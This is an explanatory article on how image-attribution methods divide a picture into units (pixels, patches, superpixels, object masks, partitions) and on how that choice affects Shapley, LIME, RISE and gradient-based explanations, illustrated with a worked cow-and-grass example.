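# Choosing the units of explanation for image attribution: pixels, patches, superpixels, object masks and full-scene partitions

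## Attributing a classifier's output to parts of an image

Image attribution methods explain the output of an image classifier, a program (today almost always a neural network) that gives a picture a score for each category it has learned, such as "cow" or "school bus". An attribution method assigns a number to each part of the picture. A positive number means that the part raised the score for the category in question, a negative number means that it lowered the score, and a number near zero means that the score would have been much the same without it. Developers use these numbers to check whether a classifier has learned to recognise an object or something that often appears with it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the highway behind them. Such a classifier can do well on test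 photographs that resemble its training data but fail when the background changes.

Before scoring an image, one has to divide it into units. A *unit* is a part of the image that receives one attribution score (papers also call it a feature, a player or a region). It could be a single pixel, a square from a grid, an area of similar colour or a whole object, such as a cow. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that this division is part of the explanation method, not a neutral step before it, because it determines how many scores there are and what each one refers to.

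### One score for one image

A classifier returns many scores, and an attribution explains one of them at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran ResNet-50, a widely used network, on a photograph of two birds. The network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%. A separate attribution for the "person" score put most of the weight on the left-hand bird, parts of which the network had confused with a person.

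The explanation also applies to only one image, so this kind of attribution is called local. Grass may greatly affect the score for "cow" in one photograph and barely affect it in another. The score can be the probability the classifier assigns to the class or the raw number from which the network computes that probability. The examples below use probabilities.

### Removing a unit

The most direct way to test whether part of an image affected a classifier's output is to remove it and run the classifier again. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work this way. They describe each by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's effect. Their scheme takes the features as given, which suits a table of patient data with columns for age and blood pressure, but a photograph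 has no such ready-made division. To explain one class score, a removal-based method for images must specify what the units are, what replaces a removed unit, and how to combine the measured effects into one score per unit.

Most classifiers accept only complete images, so *removing* a unit means overwriting its pixels with something uninformative. Black and grey are common fills. Blurring is also common, though it leaves large smooth shapes such as mountains more or less in place, as Covert and colleagues point out. A generative model can also inpaint the gap with plausible surroundings, which makes the altered image look more natural but takes extra computation and makes the explanation depend on a second model's behaviour. The fill also affects what the experiment measures. Mucsányi and colleagues observe that if a picture of a dog replaces a piece of a cat, the experiment measures which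 parts of the image favour "cat" over "dog" rather than the effect of the missing piece.

With units and fill settled, the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the image becomes a function of sets. Number the units from 1 to $n$ and write $N$ for the set of all of them. A *coalition* $S$ is the set of units left visible in one altered copy. The *value function* is the classifier's score for the explained class when only those units are visible:

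$$v(S) = f_c(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $f_c$ is the score for class $c$, $x_S$ is the original pixels of the units in $S$, and $r_{\bar S}$ is the fill everywhere else. So $v(N)$ is the score for the untouched image, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score when every unit is replaced by the fill. $v(\varnothing)$ is seldom exactly zero, because a classifier gives some score for "cow" even to a grey rectangle.

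Suppose a photograph of a cow standing on grass is divided into two units, the cow and the grass, that together cover the whole image. The classifier's score for "cow" is 0.95 with both visible, 0.60 with only the cow, 0.25 with only the grass and 0.05 with neither. These numbers are invented, but Petsiuk and colleagues mention the real possibility that a classifier has learned to use grass to detect cows.

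Adding the grass to an otherwise blank image raises the classifier's output by 0.20 (from 0.05 to 0.25), while adding it next to a visible cow raises the output by 0.35 (from 0.60 to 0.95). The 0.15 difference comes from the cow and the grass acting together, and every rule for combining effects has to handle it in some way.

| Rule | Cow | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when the unit alone is removed | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
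| Rise in score when the unit alone is revealed | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Mean score over the coalitions that include the unit | 0.775 | 0.60 | 1.375 |
| Shapley value | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.90 |

The whole image scores 0.90 more than the blank one. Removing one unit at a time, or occlusion, counts the joint 0.15 twice, once for the cow and once for the grass, so the total exceeds 0.90. Revealing one unit at a time leaves the joint 0.15 out entirely. The third row uses the mean, as RISE does with random masks over pixels. The grass gets 0.60 largely because one of the two coalitions containing it also contains the cow, so these means can rank the units but do not divide up the score.

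### The Shapley value

The last row of the table comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together according to each player's contribution. For images, the units are the players and the class score is the earnings. When the units are revealed one at a time on a blank image, the score can change as each one appears. A unit's *Shapley value* is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

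The two units can be added in two orders. Adding the cow first raises the score from 0.05 to 0.60, an effect of 0.55. Adding it second raises the score from 0.25 to 0.95, an effect of 0.70. The average is 0.625. The grass has effects of 0.20 and 0.35, which average 0.275. Averaging splits the joint effect of 0.15 equally between the cow and the grass.

For $n$ units the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

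The bracketed term is the effect of adding unit $i$ to a coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the units in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The values always add up:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

This property is called *efficiency*. In any single order, the score changes from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$ as the units appear one at a time, so the changes must sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, and averaging over orders preserves that sum. In the example, 0.625 + 0.275 = 0.95 − 0.05. The sum accounts only for the parts of the image that the units cover, which is one reason to want units that together make up the whole image.

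Shapley values have three further properties: two units with identical effects on every coalition get the same value, a unit that never changes the score gets zero, and adding two value functions adds their Shapley values. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. But the theorem takes the set of players and $v$ as given and does not help in choosing either. Changing the fill or the division of the image creates a different game with its own correct answer. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a heatmap means little unless its assumptions are reported with it.

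Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of units grows, because it needs $v(S)$ for every coalition, and $n$ units have $2^n$ coalitions. The cow and the grass require four runs of the classifier, while 20 units require about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact computation at roughly 20 units. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, and the number of coalitions of single pixels has more than 15,000 digits. In practice, programs draw random orders of the units and average the effects they observe. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

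### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME hides random sets of units and fits a linear formula to the classifier's responses.

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the image into superpixels, small connected regions of similar colour. Quickshift, which groups pixels by colour and position, is a usual choice.
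2. The program makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels hidden. In the original paper the hidden ones turn grey. By default, according to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the software hides each superpixel with probability one half and paints it in its own average colour.
3. The classifier scores every copy for the class under explanation.
4. Each copy receives a weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies with little hidden count for more.
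5. The program fits a linear model $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n$ to the scores by weighted least squares, with $z_i = 1$ if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score of superpixel $i$.

Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of non-zero coefficients so that a person would have only a few regions to look at. They tried the method on an image to which Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and showed up to ten superpixels for each class. One explanation took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

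The cow photograph has two units in place of superpixels, so there are only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.625 for the cow and 0.275 for the grass, the same as the Shapley values. With three or more units, the coefficients and Shapley values generally differ. Equal weights then give the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but averages over coalitions instead of orders and lacks efficiency. If the weights instead decrease with distance, with $D^2$ as the number of hidden units and $\sigma = 1$, the untouched image has weight 1, a copy with one unit hidden about 0.37, and the blank copy about 0.14. The coefficients become roughly 0.66 and 0.31, closer to the figures for removing one unit at a time, and they sum to 0.97 instead of 0.90.

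The weights can also be set so that the fit does return Shapley values for any number of units. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed this and introduced KernelSHAP, a method based on it. KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the untouched image and the blank one, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly and so restores efficiency. Procedures that look very different can thus be variations on one regression, applied to whatever units were chosen in the first step.

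### Methods that use gradients

Gradient methods measure how fast the class score changes as one pixel's value changes very slightly, without removing any part of the image. A saliency map shows the absolute value of this rate for each pixel, and one forward and backward pass computes all the rates. The maps tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added. Both methods can miss a decisive pixel if the score is flat around the image. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a blank baseline image to the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Its scores sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two images, a counterpart of efficiency. But a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, as Mucsányi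 and colleagues note, the black body of a camera receives no attribution for the class "camera". Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network, whereas removal needs only its outputs. Gradient methods also score individual pixels by default, though one can add up the scores over a larger region afterwards.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Scores can look sensible to a person and still misdescribe the classifier. *Faithfulness* is how well the scores reflect what the classifier used, and the two most common measures of it come from Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion score is computed by removing pixels from the whole image, from most to least important according to the attribution, while recording the class score. If the attribution is right, the class score should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion score is computed by starting from an image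 without information and revealing pixels in the same order. The class score should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the two areas as integrals. Let $P$ be the set of all pixels and $P_q$ the fraction $q$ of them with the highest attributions, and let $v$ take sets of pixels. Then

$$\text{insertion} = \int_0^1 v(P_q)\,dq, \qquad \text{deletion} = \int_0^1 v(P \setminus P_q)\,dq$$

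Suppose the cow fills 30% of the photograph and the class score changes linearly as each unit appears or disappears. Ranking the cow above the grass gives a deletion score of 0.285 and an insertion score of 0.64. Ranking the grass first swaps the two scores, so the attribution looks bad on both metrics.

These measures also need a fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. Such artefacts are one of several weaknesses in comparisons between different kinds of unit.

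### The candidate units

Researchers have mostly chosen among five kinds of unit.

- A *pixel* is the smallest element of the digital image.
- A *patch* is a square cell of a regular grid laid over the image.
- A *superpixel* is a small connected region of pixels with similar colour, found without knowing what the image shows.
- An *instance mask* is the set of pixels belonging to one individual object, such as one cow in a herd.
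- A *full-scene partition* assigns every pixel to exactly one region, background included, so that the grass and the sky become units alongside the cow.

Units should be few enough to compute with, since each additional one doubles the number of coalitions. They should also be recognisable, because a person has to read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of weighted features, even if every weight can be inspected. Finally, units should allow a faithful account of the classifier, though no choice of units guarantees one. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Because the tint covers the whole image, no list of present and absent superpixels can express it.

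Units that meet one demand tend to do worse on another. The cow and the grass are easy to recognise, and four runs of the classifier are enough to compute their Shapley values exactly. But if the four scores stayed the same, the cow would get 0.625 whether the classifier had responded to its head, its hide or a yellow tag in its ear. Smaller units could distinguish these cases, but they would need many more runs and would include fragments that have no name.

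## Why the units should partition the image

The Shapley values of the cow and the grass sum to 0.90, the whole change in the classifier's score, because the two units make up the entire photograph and share no pixels. A set of units with both properties is a *partition*. Let $P$ again be the set of all pixels, and write $U_1, \dots, U_n$ for the units, each of which is a set of pixels. A partition satisfies

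$$U_1 \cup \dots \cup U_n = P \ \text{ (coverage)}, \qquad U_i \cap U_j = \varnothing \ \text{ for } i \neq j \ \text{ (no overlap)}$$

so every pixel belongs to exactly one unit.

Mucsányi and colleagues state the requirement outright. They ask whether all the features of an image, gathered together, must give back the original, and answer yes: "we generally wish to partition the image with features". Their support for this is a single example, that masks of individual objects leave out background such as road and sky. Nor can the rule apply to everything they count as a feature. Their list includes attributes such as "furry" and "cute", and no pile of adjectives reassembles into a photograph. For units made of pixels, though, the requirement follows from what a removal experiment measures:

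1. The quantity to explain is $v(P) - v(\varnothing)$, the full change in score from blank canvas to untouched image.
2. Any pixel might contribute to that difference. Nobody knows before running the classifier that the background has no effect.
3. The only way to measure a pixel's effect by removal is to compare copies in which it is visible with copies in which it is not. Each pixel therefore has to belong to at least one unit.
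4. A unit's score should be the effect of revealing that unit. Its pixels have to appear when the unit joins the coalition and disappear when it leaves. A pixel that belongs to two units cannot do this for both of them when one is present and the other absent, so each pixel can belong to at most one unit.

### Pixels that belong to no unit

Suppose a developer supplies a mask of the cow and nothing else. The grass is then the *remainder* $B$, the pixels that belong to no unit. The program still has to assign values to these pixels in every altered copy, and there are two simple options.

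If $B$ always stays visible, the emptiest copy shows $B$ instead of a blank canvas. The Shapley values then sum to

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(P) - v(B)$$

and the effect of $B$ on its own, $v(B) - v(\varnothing)$, goes unreported. If $B$ always stays hidden, even the fullest copy lacks it, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(P \setminus B) - v(\varnothing)$$

These scores describe a different image, a cow cut out and pasted onto grey, which the classifier scores at 0.60 instead of 0.95.

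| Treatment of the grass | Cow | Grass | Sum | Left out of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 0.70 | no score | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Always hidden | 0.55 | no score | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A unit of its own | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.90 | 0 |

The cow's score is also wrong as a share of the total, since it includes either all of the joint 0.15 or none of it.

A program cannot detect the gap by checking its own arithmetic. In each of the first two rows, the score equals the difference between the fullest and emptiest copies the program made, so efficiency holds within the smaller game. Even a sum of 0.90 would not prove that the remainder can be ignored. In a variant of the example, the grass alone scores 0.05, the same as a blank canvas, while the cow alone still scores 0.60 and the full photograph 0.95. If the grass is always visible, the cow gets the entire 0.90, although 0.35 of it is lost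 when the grass is hidden. If both are units, the cow gets 0.725 and the grass 0.175.

How the remainder is treated can also determine whether another unit seems to matter at all. Suppose a picture contains only a fence and grass, and either one alone raises the score for "cow" from 0.05 to 0.25, perhaps because the classifier responds to any sign of farmland. Showing both raises it no further. If the fence is the only unit and the grass stays visible, the fence gets zero, and a developer who saw only that result would conclude that the classifier ignores fences. If the grass stays hidden, the fence gets 0.20. If both are units, each gets 0.10.

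Recent methods can still leave part of the image outside every unit. The units in *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) are light and dark shapes that an algorithm finds in the image, some nested inside others. The background outside these shapes keeps its original pixels in every altered copy, so it never receives a score, however much the classifier relies on it.

Leaving the grass visible is reasonable if a developer only wants to know how much the cow adds to this particular field, and 0.70 is the right answer to that question. But the developer cannot present 0.70 as the cow's share of the full score, or conclude from the grass's missing score that it had no effect.

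The easiest fix is to make the remainder a unit. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) does this for genes. To explain networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast cancer tumours, it groups thousands of genes into known biological pathways and puts genes that belong to no pathway in a residual group. The residual group's score shows how much of the prediction comes from genes outside those pathways.

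For the cow photograph, the same step makes "everything except the cow" a second unit and again gives scores of 0.625 and 0.275. A residual can still be hard to interpret because it combines everything the other units missed. If it contains grass that raises the score by 0.20 and a sofa that lowers it by 0.20, and the two do not interact, its score is zero. The accounting is complete, but the developer learns nothing about the grass or the sofa.

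### Pixels that belong to several units

Overlapping units cause a different problem. Suppose a cow consists of a head and a body, and the classifier's score is 0.4 with only the head visible, 0.2 with only the body, 0.6 with both and zero with neither. The effects add, so as separate units the head gets 0.4 and the body 0.2.

If the units are now "whole cow" and "head", the head's pixels belong to both, so the program needs a rule for copies in which one unit is present and the other absent. One natural rule keeps a pixel if any unit containing it is present. Revealing the whole cow first raises the score by 0.6, and revealing it after the head raises the score by 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Revealing the head first raises the score by 0.4, and revealing it second adds nothing because it is already visible as part of the cow, so its Shapley value is 0.2.

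The two values sum to 0.6, as efficiency requires. But the head's score has fallen by half, though the classifier and the photograph are the same, because in one of the two orders the program added the head when it was already visible. When units overlap, the program can treat a unit as absent while its pixels are still visible as part of another unit.

The distortion grows when the program draws the scores as a heatmap. Heatmaps commonly give each pixel the sum of the scores of all units that contain it, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do. The head's pixels then show 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the body's pixels show 0.4, twice the body's effect on its own (0.2). Someone who adds the map's values for the two regions gets 1.0 for a cow whose total effect was 0.6.

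Under a rival rule, a pixel is removed if any unit containing it is absent. If only "head" is present, the entire animal is blanked because "whole cow" is absent. If only "whole cow" is present, the head is removed and the rest of the body stays. The altered copies look quite different from those under the first rule, but the Shapley values are the same, 0.4 for the whole cow and 0.2 for the head.

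The two rules agree in this example because the effects add. Under the first rule, a shared pixel appears when the first of its units arrives, and under the rival rule it appears when the last one does. If the pixel's effect is the same whatever else is visible, this timing makes no difference. Each of the $k$ units that hold the pixel is equally likely to arrive first, and equally likely to arrive last, so each receives $1/k$ of its effect. The values can differ when parts of the image interact. If the score for the complete cow is 0.8 instead of 0.6, because head and body together add 0.2 beyond their separate effects, the first rule gives the whole cow 0.6 and the head 0.2, while the rival rule gives them 0.5 and 0.3.

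The problem is easier to see with duplicate masks. For the photograph of the cow on grass, a segmentation program might propose two identical masks of the cow and one of the grass.

| Units and rule | Cow | Second cow mask | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and grass, no duplicate | 0.625 | none | 0.275 | 0.90 |
| A pixel stays if any unit holding it is present | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
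| A pixel goes if any unit holding it is absent | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Add up scores within each group, then rescale | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0.90 |

Under the first overlap rule, the cow and the grass tie. A developer reading the ranking would think that the classifier relied on the grass as much as on the cow, even though the only change was a redundant entry in the list of masks.

The last row follows the remedy of Chen and colleagues for genes that belong to several pathways. They first compute a score for every feature and add up the scores within each group. These sums match the total only if the groups are disjoint and cover all the features. If a gene sits in two pathways, its score counts twice, so they scale down all the group scores by the same factor to restore the total. In the cow photograph, the pixel scores are assumed to add up to 0.625 over the cow and 0.275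 over the grass. Counting the cow twice raises the sum from 0.9 to 1.525, so every score shrinks by about 41%. The grass drops from 0.275 to 0.162, although it overlaps with nothing. The same duplicate raised the grass to 0.30 under the first overlap rule.

All four rows sum to 0.90, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores mean what they appear to mean. An author who lets units overlap also has to report the rule for removing pixels, and not all do. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses object masks as units and defines the value of a coalition $S$ as the classifier's output after masking all the concepts outside $S$. Read literally, that is the rival rule, under which a pixel is removed if any absent mask contains it, and pixels in no mask always stay. But the paper also describes the resulting image as one "with only concepts in S", which suggests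 that pixels in no mask should be removed. For a partition the two descriptions would agree. The masks come from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model whose masks overlap and do not partition the image, as Rashid and colleagues point out.

Rashid and colleagues have a practical reason to want a partition, because their method repeatedly splits a region in two and divides its score between the halves. They define the groups the method works on as disjoint sets that together contain every pixel. If the halves shared pixels, there would be no unique way to divide the score.

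### Methods that use overlapping masks on purpose

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides parts of the image with thousands of heavily overlapping masks, which seems at first to break the rule against overlap. To make each mask, the program fills a coarse grid at random with ones and zeros. It enlarges the grid beyond the size of the image, smoothing the transitions between cells, and then crops the result at a random position so that the cell borders don't always fall in the same place. Multiplying the image by the mask dims some areas and blacks out others.

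The score of a pixel $p$ is the average class score over masks that leave the pixel visible:

$$s(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_c(x \odot M) \mid M(p) = 1\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is a random mask and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. To estimate the average, the program weights each mask by the class score it produced, adds up the weighted masks, and divides by the number of masks and by the mask's average value.

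This procedure scores the pixels, which do partition the image, and uses the masks only to sample coalitions. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because switching pixels on and off independently can disturb a classifier in ways that have little to do with the picture's content, and because there are far too many possible pixel masks to sample well. Coarse masks reduce the resolution of the scores, since neighbouring pixels nearly always dim together and each one's score includes much of its neighbours' effect.

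RISE's units form a partition, but it lacks complete accounting because its averages do not divide up the score. Complete accounting needs both a partition and an efficient rule for combining the effects, such as the Shapley value.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) poses a more serious challenge by arguing that the units should overlap. It starts from a result about additive scores. Suppose, for example, that a classifier's output rises by 1 when a cow's horns and face are both visible, and by another 1 when its face and legs are both visible. None of the three parts raises the output alone. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the horns, 1 for the face and 0.5 for the legs. They sum to the correct total of 2, but 0.5 overstates the effect of the horns alone, which is zero.

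Two overlapping groups, "horns and face" and "face and legs", do better than any partition of the three parts, whether it keeps them separate, joins two of them or joins all three. Each group has a score of 1, which counts only when all of the group's parts are visible. These scores give the right output for all eight combinations of visible parts.

You et al. prove a general version. When a function is a sum of products of features, scores for groups of features can have zero error if each product has one group containing exactly its features. They also show that scores for single features must have some error when two products share features. In their calculations, this error grew exponentially with the number of features.

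Their method applies this to images as follows:

1. A trained module looks at the whole image and forms up to 20 groups, each containing the 20% of patches that it rates highest. The groups may share patches.
2. An existing classifier, left unchanged, scores a copy of the image for each group with everything outside the group removed.
3. A second trained module gives each group a weight, and many of the weights can be zero.
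4. The prediction is the weighted sum of the classifier's outputs on the groups.

Overlap causes no ambiguity here. The classifier processes each group in a separate copy of the image, and the prediction is defined as the sum of the groups' contributions. Dropping a group removes one term from that sum, so there is no need to decide whether a shared patch is visible. In tests with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups, accuracy stopped improving at five. Five is also the largest number of 20% groups that could fit without overlap, but the method does not prevent them from overlapping.

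The sum is a new classifier, and it is less accurate than the original network. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, it misclassified 26.7% of images, against 9.7% for the original. Its scores explain the new classifier exactly, but they do not divide up the original network's output for the whole image. There can also still be a remainder, because the module that forms the groups sees the entire image, so a patch outside every group can influence the result. You et al. tested for one form of this influence by training a separate network to guess the class from the groups' outlines alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, whereas outlines from some rival methods allowed more than 10%. The groups' outlines therefore do not seem to reveal the class, though the test cannot rule out subtler effects.

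For someone explaining an existing classifier, the horns-and-face example is a good reason to report joint effects but a weaker reason to let units overlap. They can keep horns, face and legs as separate units and add a score for each pair, with 1 for horns and face and 1 for face and legs. Every pixel still belongs to one unit, "absent" still means hidden, and the pair scores contain the information missing from the single-unit scores.

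### Complete accounting and sensible units

When the units partition the image, each coalition specifies exactly one altered image, and Shapley values computed on these images divide the full difference $v(P) - v(\varnothing)$ among regions that do not overlap. Outside image analysis, *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) likewise partitions the columns of a data table into groups and treats each group as one player, and the group scores keep all the usual Shapley properties.

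None of this determines which partition to use, and even ten pixels can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. Treating the whole photograph as a single unit is one partition, with a single score of 0.90. Another divides it into left and right halves, each with part of the cow and part of the grass. The two scores would again sum to 0.90, but they wouldn't show whether the classifier needed the grass. A chessboard pattern, with the black squares as one unit and the white squares as the other, also passes both tests. Mucsányi and colleagues themselves cite completeness axioms, which require scores to add up in this way, as an example of theoretical beauty that researchers should rank below usefulness to people.

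Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features and offer two strategies. The first groups features by practical meaning. In a model of house prices, the distances to shops, public transport and a gym could form a group called "locality", and a hot tub and a wine cellar could be grouped as luxury amenities. The second groups features that are statistically dependent, because Shapley values divide the joint contribution of such features among them, which makes it easy to miss. In an image, object masks follow the first strategy, and superpixels come closer to the second, since neighbouring pixels of similar colour tend to vary together. Jullum and colleagues also suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. For example, a developer who suspects that a classifier recognises cows by their pasture or ear tags needs the grass as a separate unit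 in one grouping and much smaller units for the tags in another.

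## Single pixels and square patches

A detail as small as an ear tag calls for small units, and the single pixel is the smallest. Pixels and the cells of a regular grid both partition an image without regard to its content, so they need no segmentation algorithm and are the same for every image of a given size.

### Why one pixel hardly matters

In a hypothetical example, the cow in the photograph wears a yellow ear tag of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier adds 0.4 to the score for "cow" if at least 128 of the tag's 256 pixels are visible and nothing otherwise, whatever the rest of the picture contains. A real network would not have so sharp a threshold, but neighbouring pixels do carry much the same information, and a few can usually substitute for the others.

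Removing one pixel of the tag leaves 255, so the score doesn't change, and revealing one pixel on a blank canvas doesn't change it either. Any rule that tests pixels one at a time therefore gives every tag pixel a zero, although hiding the whole tag lowers the score by 0.4. Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging over every order in which the pixels could be revealed. In any order, the 128th tag pixel to appear raises the score by the full 0.4, and each of the 256 is equally likely to be the 128th. Each pixel therefore gets 0.4/256, or about 0.0016, for a total of 0.4.

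That number is hard to compute. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many for exact calculation, and sampling is hardly more practical. In a random order, a given tag pixel has an effect of 0.4 one time in 256 and no effect otherwise. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value takes 25,500 random orders. Each order needs about 50,000 runs of the classifier, so one photograph needs about 1.3 billion. RISE works with thousands of runs only because it uses coarse masks, which lower the resolution.

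### What a gradient map measures

Gradient maps do give every pixel its own number at little cost, but they answer a different question. The map is the derivative of the class score with respect to the image,

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

so each entry concerns a very slight change to one pixel, not its removal. The pixels of the ear tag all have a gradient of zero, since a slight change of shade leaves them visible and the score flat, yet the tag is worth 0.4.

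The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the score depends on the brightness $t$ of one pixel, from 0 to 1, as $0.1t + 0.001\sin(1000t)$. Turning the pixel from black to white raises the score by about 0.1, and the sine term never changes it by more than 0.001. But the slope of the sine term reaches 1, ten times the slope of the linear term, so the gradient at any one brightness gives almost no information about the pixel's overall effect.

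Networks seem to behave somewhat like this. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply. A map of such derivatives looks like scattered speckle. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) traces the swings to activation functions such as ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero because it outputs zero for any negative input. Smilkov and colleagues did not rule out that the speckle is accurate and that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision.

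Later evidence suggests that at least part of it comes from the network's architecture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard pattern in the gradients of ResNet-50 after max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the cause is not something the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the pattern.

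SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image to smooth out the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, though they judged the maps by eye. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of the classifier's score after smoothing over nearby images. In the ripple example, averaging enough copies with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 gives the correct slope of 0.1. The ear tag still gets an attribution of zero unless the noise is strong enough to make its pixels unrecognisable.

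In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) proved that taking a gradient amplifies rapid fluctuations in the score, while adding noise suppresses them. Together they select a middle band of frequencies, and the noise level determines which band. Changing the noise level can make a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients produce contradictory maps of the same image.

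### Smoothing and pooling pixel scores

Several recent methods try to repair pixel scores. The simplest, from Muzellec and colleagues, filters fine-grained variation out of gradient maps, using a cut-off tuned to each network and attribution method. They report better insertion and deletion scores for every gradient method they tried, but they chose the cut-off to maximise the difference between those two scores on training images, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. *AdaptGrad* (2024) addresses a flaw in SmoothGrad, which adds noise that pushes some pixels outside the valid range and so introduces new noise into the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) smooths the network's internal layers during training, which gives cleaner maps, but they explain a different classifier from the one trained without smoothing.

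Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2024), in *Leveraging Local Structure for Improving Model Explanations*, object to scoring pixels independently at all, because networks respond to clusters of related pixels. Their method, IProp, starts from any pixel map $A$ and lets scores spread between neighbours of similar colour until they settle at

$$A' = A + \gamma P A'$$

where $P$ holds the similarities between neighbouring pixels, scaled so that each row sums to 1, and $\gamma$ controls how far scores travel. They prefer this to giving every pixel in a fixed segment the same score, since a segmentation algorithm may cut one object in two or merge two objects. But spreading does not preserve the total. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a map with equal scores everywhere simply doubles, so $A'$ no longer divides up the classifier's output even if $A$ did.

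Other methods pool pixel scores into larger regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) partitions each map into squares, superpixels or regions from an anatomical atlas, then ranks them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the scores within named segments and then across photographs. In a test with a planted watermark, the watermark averaged 0.0135 per pixel, compared with 0.0051 for "mane" and 0.0013 for "hooves".

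Averaging pixel scores favours small, intense regions, whereas summing them preserves their total, if that total is meaningful, as it is with Integrated Gradients. Neither the mean nor the sum equals the effect of removing the region. The ear tag's 256 pixel gradients are all zero, so their sum is zero, and no pooling rule can recover the 0.4 that the pixel scores missed.

### Patches as a transformer's own units

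Grouping pixels before the measurement avoids that problem. The usual grid divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down. Exact Shapley values would still need about $10^{59}$ coalitions, but a random order takes 196 runs instead of 50,176.

This grid comes from the vision transformer, or ViT, a network that cuts its input into such patches. It turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and passes the tokens through attention layers, where each token can draw information from every other. These layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can remove a patch by deleting its token instead of filling the patch with grey or black. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50, however, slides filters across the image and needs a value for every pixel.

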